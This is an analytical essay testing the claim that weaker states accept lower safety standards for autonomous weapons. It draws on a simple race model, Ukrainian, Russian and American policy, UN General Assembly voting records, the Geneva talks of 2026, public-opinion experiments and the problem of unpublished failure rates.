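When two teams are bitter rivals, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with 0.4 chooses only 0.2. This supports the claim about weaker states, since a team that knows it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. But the stronger team still wins, by 0.4 to 0.2 after subtracting safety from capability, so the weaker team's recklessness never causes the disaster.

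The result changes when every team knows every other team's capability. Let ∆ be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, and its expected payoff would be about s − ∆. If it let the leader win, it would get s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − ∆ ≤ s(1 − e)

s ≤ ∆ ÷ e

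The leader therefore chooses a safety level of ∆ ÷ e, or complete safety if that is more than 1. This means the stronger side chooses less safety when its rival is close behind. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, but a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

The war between Russia and Ukraine is closest to this last case, since both armies take apart captured drones and know roughly what the other side can do. Under the model, the stronger side would then be careless when the gap is small, and China, which is far ahead of Taiwan, could be cautious.

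The model fits war imperfectly. It considers only the winner's safety, but both armies' weapons can kill civilians. It also gives every team the same enmity, but Ukraine is fighting for its survival and the United States was not when it bombed Iran. More enmity lowers safety in all three of the model's cases, so a state with a great deal to lose may cut corners even if it is richer than its enemy.

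The model also leaves out the harm done by waiting. Suppose that a new guided drone would save 20 soldiers a month in a war, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. Six months of testing would save 5 lives on average, but 120 soldiers would die whom the drone could have saved. A state at peace loses nobody while it waits, so it should test. This calculation does not depend on either side's budget.

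An army may also care less about another country's civilians than its own. Most of the fighting takes place in Ukraine, where a mistake by either side would usually kill Ukrainians, so Ukraine, the weaker side, has more reason to be careful.

### Ukraine's rules and a strike near Bakhmut

Ukraine does much of its testing at the front. The defence ministry has shortened its procedures for approving new drones for service, and it now ranks models by their results in combat. Combat testing quickly shows whether a drone reaches its target, but it shows much less about mistakes, because a drone stops sending pictures when it explodes and crews may never learn what it hit.

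Ukraine's rules on human control are strict. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Units therefore know that a person must check the target, but there is no public standard for how reliable the software has to be.

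Ukrainian forces may not always have kept a person in charge. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* about an attack near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. Ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator flew towards Russian positions, instructed to attack whatever they saw. Crews later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 calls this the only evidence that weapons have killed soldiers with no person involved between detection and strike.

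The account comes from one man in the defence industry, who may have a commercial reason to make Ukrainian technology sound advanced. The ministry's current rules may also date from after the attack. If the account is accurate, both sides have let drones choose their targets, though Russia has kept using its V2U and nobody has described a second Ukrainian attack like this one. People still controlled where and when the quadcopters flew. That may have made a mistake less likely, because they flew near Bakhmut, a ruined city that most civilians had left, and not over Kyiv.

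The usual defence of Ukraine's practice is that the country is fighting to survive. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. He calls the case for requiring a human check "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to fast software and gain nothing by disagreeing with it.

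This goes too far, since an operator who stops a drone from hitting a civilian car has saved someone's life. But this check depends on operators being willing to overrule the software. If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of targets and operators catch one mistake in five, 4 per cent of strikes will still be mistakes.

### Russia's priorities and the American directive

A Russian diplomat told a United Nations debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI. Russia says that the existing laws of war are enough. It prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the expert group in Geneva, whose work its delegate welcomed at the General Assembly in 2025, according to a UN transcript. That group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any proposal there.

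The American rules are more detailed. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so Ukraine's rule is stricter on this point, though the American testing rules are stricter than any Ukraine has published.

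American policy has since moved towards speed. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) contrasts President Biden's emphasis on testing and international declarations with President Trump's emphasis on removing regulations. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that oversees operational testing to be cut by about half. In a January 2026 memo, he called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI.

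CIGI also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic said it would not allow use in such weapons until its models could reliably avoid attacking civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. The Pentagon made a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, the same day. OpenAI said its deal kept its models in the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons.

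In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, former army aviation officer Steckler (2026) warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make conflict more likely. It could also slow the adoption of AI, because troops will use only systems they trust. If so, safety and speed conflict less than in the race model, where every precaution lowers a team's score.

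Steckler's explanation for American caution partly supports the claim that weaker states bet on autonomous weapons. Steckler argues that decades of military superiority left the United States with slow procedures and little reason to change them, but expects most of these barriers to fall in a total war with an equal such as China. If so, the danger a state faces matters more than its wealth.

Rich states can also keep a person in charge but give that person almost no time to decide. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify people as possible targets for air strikes. It flagged about 37,000 people, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation. At that pace, one analyst could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

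American forces have sped up targeting in a similar way. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the Pentagon's Maven system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. Unless the number of reviewers also grew, each target received less than a fiftieth of the attention it did before. Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons, because people order the strikes. Both belong to states that far outspend the enemies they used them against.

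### How states voted

The UN General Assembly has passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and governments have shown their preferences in the votes. The table draws on the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), its voting record of the same title (2024) and, for 2025, the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

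| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
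| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| All states (yes, no, abstained) | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |

The UN's account of the 2025 vote names only the states that voted no or abstained. Ukraine and the Baltic states aren't among them, so they either voted yes or didn't vote. In 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, where the Assembly considers disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The group's figure for the committee's 2025 vote was 156, so support has held up.

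The 2024 column contains the best evidence for the claim about weaker states. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which all fear Russia and have smaller economies than Russia, voted yes in 2023 but abstained in 2024. But Finland, Georgia and Moldova, which also have reason to fear Russia, voted yes in both years, and of the six that abstained, only Poland abstained again in 2025. The 2024 resolution also moved some of the discussion to New York, so a state could have abstained because it wanted the talks to stay in Geneva.

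The United States changed its vote from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, when it was as rich as before but had a new president. Even when it voted for the 2024 resolution, it vigorously opposed using the text to start treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

The six pairs of rivals used earlier to compare drone ownership do not support the claim. In 2024 Greece voted yes while Turkey abstained, Pakistan voted yes while India abstained, and Ukraine abstained while Russia voted no. Morocco and Algeria both voted yes, and Armenia voted yes while Azerbaijan didn't vote. In none of these five pairs did the weaker state show less support than the stronger one. The sixth pair can't be compared because Taiwan is not a UN member. Outside these pairs, North Korea is an exception, since it voted no and the much richer South Korea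 voted yes.

Nuclear powers have been more reluctant than poorer states to accept a UN text on human control. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. But a no vote is an imperfect sign of what a government wants to automate, because the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

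Behaviour on landmines supports the claim better. Landmines are crude autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia and have smaller economies. A state gives up more by leaving a binding treaty than by abstaining on a resolution, so this is the clearest case of weaker states relaxing a rule under threat. But Russia and the United States never joined the treaty, so the weaker states were moving towards a position that the stronger ones already held.

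### Poorer states that want a ban

Many of the poorest states support a treaty, although they should resist it most if weakness made states want looser rules. According to Common Dreams' *Call for Global Ban as Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition* (2019), 28 countries, including Costa Rica and Pakistan, supported a ban by January 2019, and Brazil, Chile and Austria had proposed a legally binding agreement. According to a UN summary, Egypt's delegate said after the 2023 committee vote that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating.

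Pakistan is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim. Its much richer rival, India, might use autonomous weapons against it, and that threat could make a ban appealing. If India can build better autonomous weapons, Pakistan gains more than it loses from a ban that both countries obey. Other states that expect to fall behind a rival may prefer a ban for the same reason.

Many other supporters give up little by asking for a ban because they have no prospect of making such weapons. Costa Rica, for example, has no army. The states with the most to lose are those that can already build autonomous weapons, or soon could, whether rich like the United States or outspent like Iran. The capacity to adopt these weapons therefore explains the votes better than weakness does, though Britain, Germany and South Korea have capable arms industries and still voted yes in 2023 and 2024.

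### From A Coruña to Geneva

Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have produced milder commitments than a ban, such as promises to use AI in line with the laws of war. About 60 countries endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its "Pathways to Action". The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, although the United States had endorsed the 2024 document and China the 2023 one.

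In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn link the fall to the split between the United States and its allies. Countries unsure of their standing with Washington hesitated to sign principles that it might oppose. On this account, a missing signature may reflect a country's alliances more than its safety standards.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert group reached consensus on a text in September 2026. The treaty's review conference then had to decide what to do with the text. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding agreement with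 "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

On 21 November the conference agreed to develop rules by 2028 but did not say whether they would be legally binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the result, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to the United States as well. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also names Israel as an opponent and says that more than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement. The main opponents were thus two of the world's largest military spenders and a state that outspends most of its neighbours.

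### What the public accepts

Governments may also have different standards because their citizens do. In *Mind over Metal* (February 2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether public attitudes differ between the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes selective reporting harder. They varied the risk they gave respondents that a weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

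In the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries studied, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more overall than respondents in the other three.

China spends less on its military than the United States does, but Germany and Brazil spend less still, and their citizens were less supportive than China's. Relative weakness therefore doesn't explain the ranking. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise weapons that their government is developing. None of the four countries was fighting a stronger invader, and the experiment did not vary whether the enemy was richer. Researchers could test the claim directly by telling half of the respondents that their country was losing to a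 stronger state and seeing whether that half tolerated more mistakes.

### Failure rates that armies don't publish

A proper comparison of standards would require knowing how often each state's weapons fail. The available hit rates come mostly from soldiers, officials and manufacturers on the side that uses the weapon. For example, UNITED24 reports a success rate of up to 95 per cent for Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance but does not give the number of trials.

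Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. Cameras also work poorly in rain, dust and smoke, and an enemy will try to deceive them. Even Waymo, whose driverless cars keep to approved roads and carry far larger sensors than a small drone could, relies on remote staff for difficult situations.

The share of a weapon's attacks that fall on the wrong targets depends on what is nearby, so it can't be worked out from a hit rate alone. Suppose that a drone's software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. At the front, with ten military vehicles for every civilian one, about 0.2 per cent of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. On a road behind the front, with ten civilian vehicles for every military one, the share would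 be about 17 per cent. A test report that gave only the 2 per cent figure would be accurate but could badly mislead a commander who moved the drone from one place to the other.

No army seems to have published figures on how often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target in combat. Russia has not done so for its V2U. The United States publishes some test results and classifies others.

Counting known accidents would not solve the problem, because armies that disclose their mistakes would look careless, while an army that never investigated its drones' mistakes would have a clean record. The public knows why American Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 because American investigators examined the mistakes and others could read their findings.
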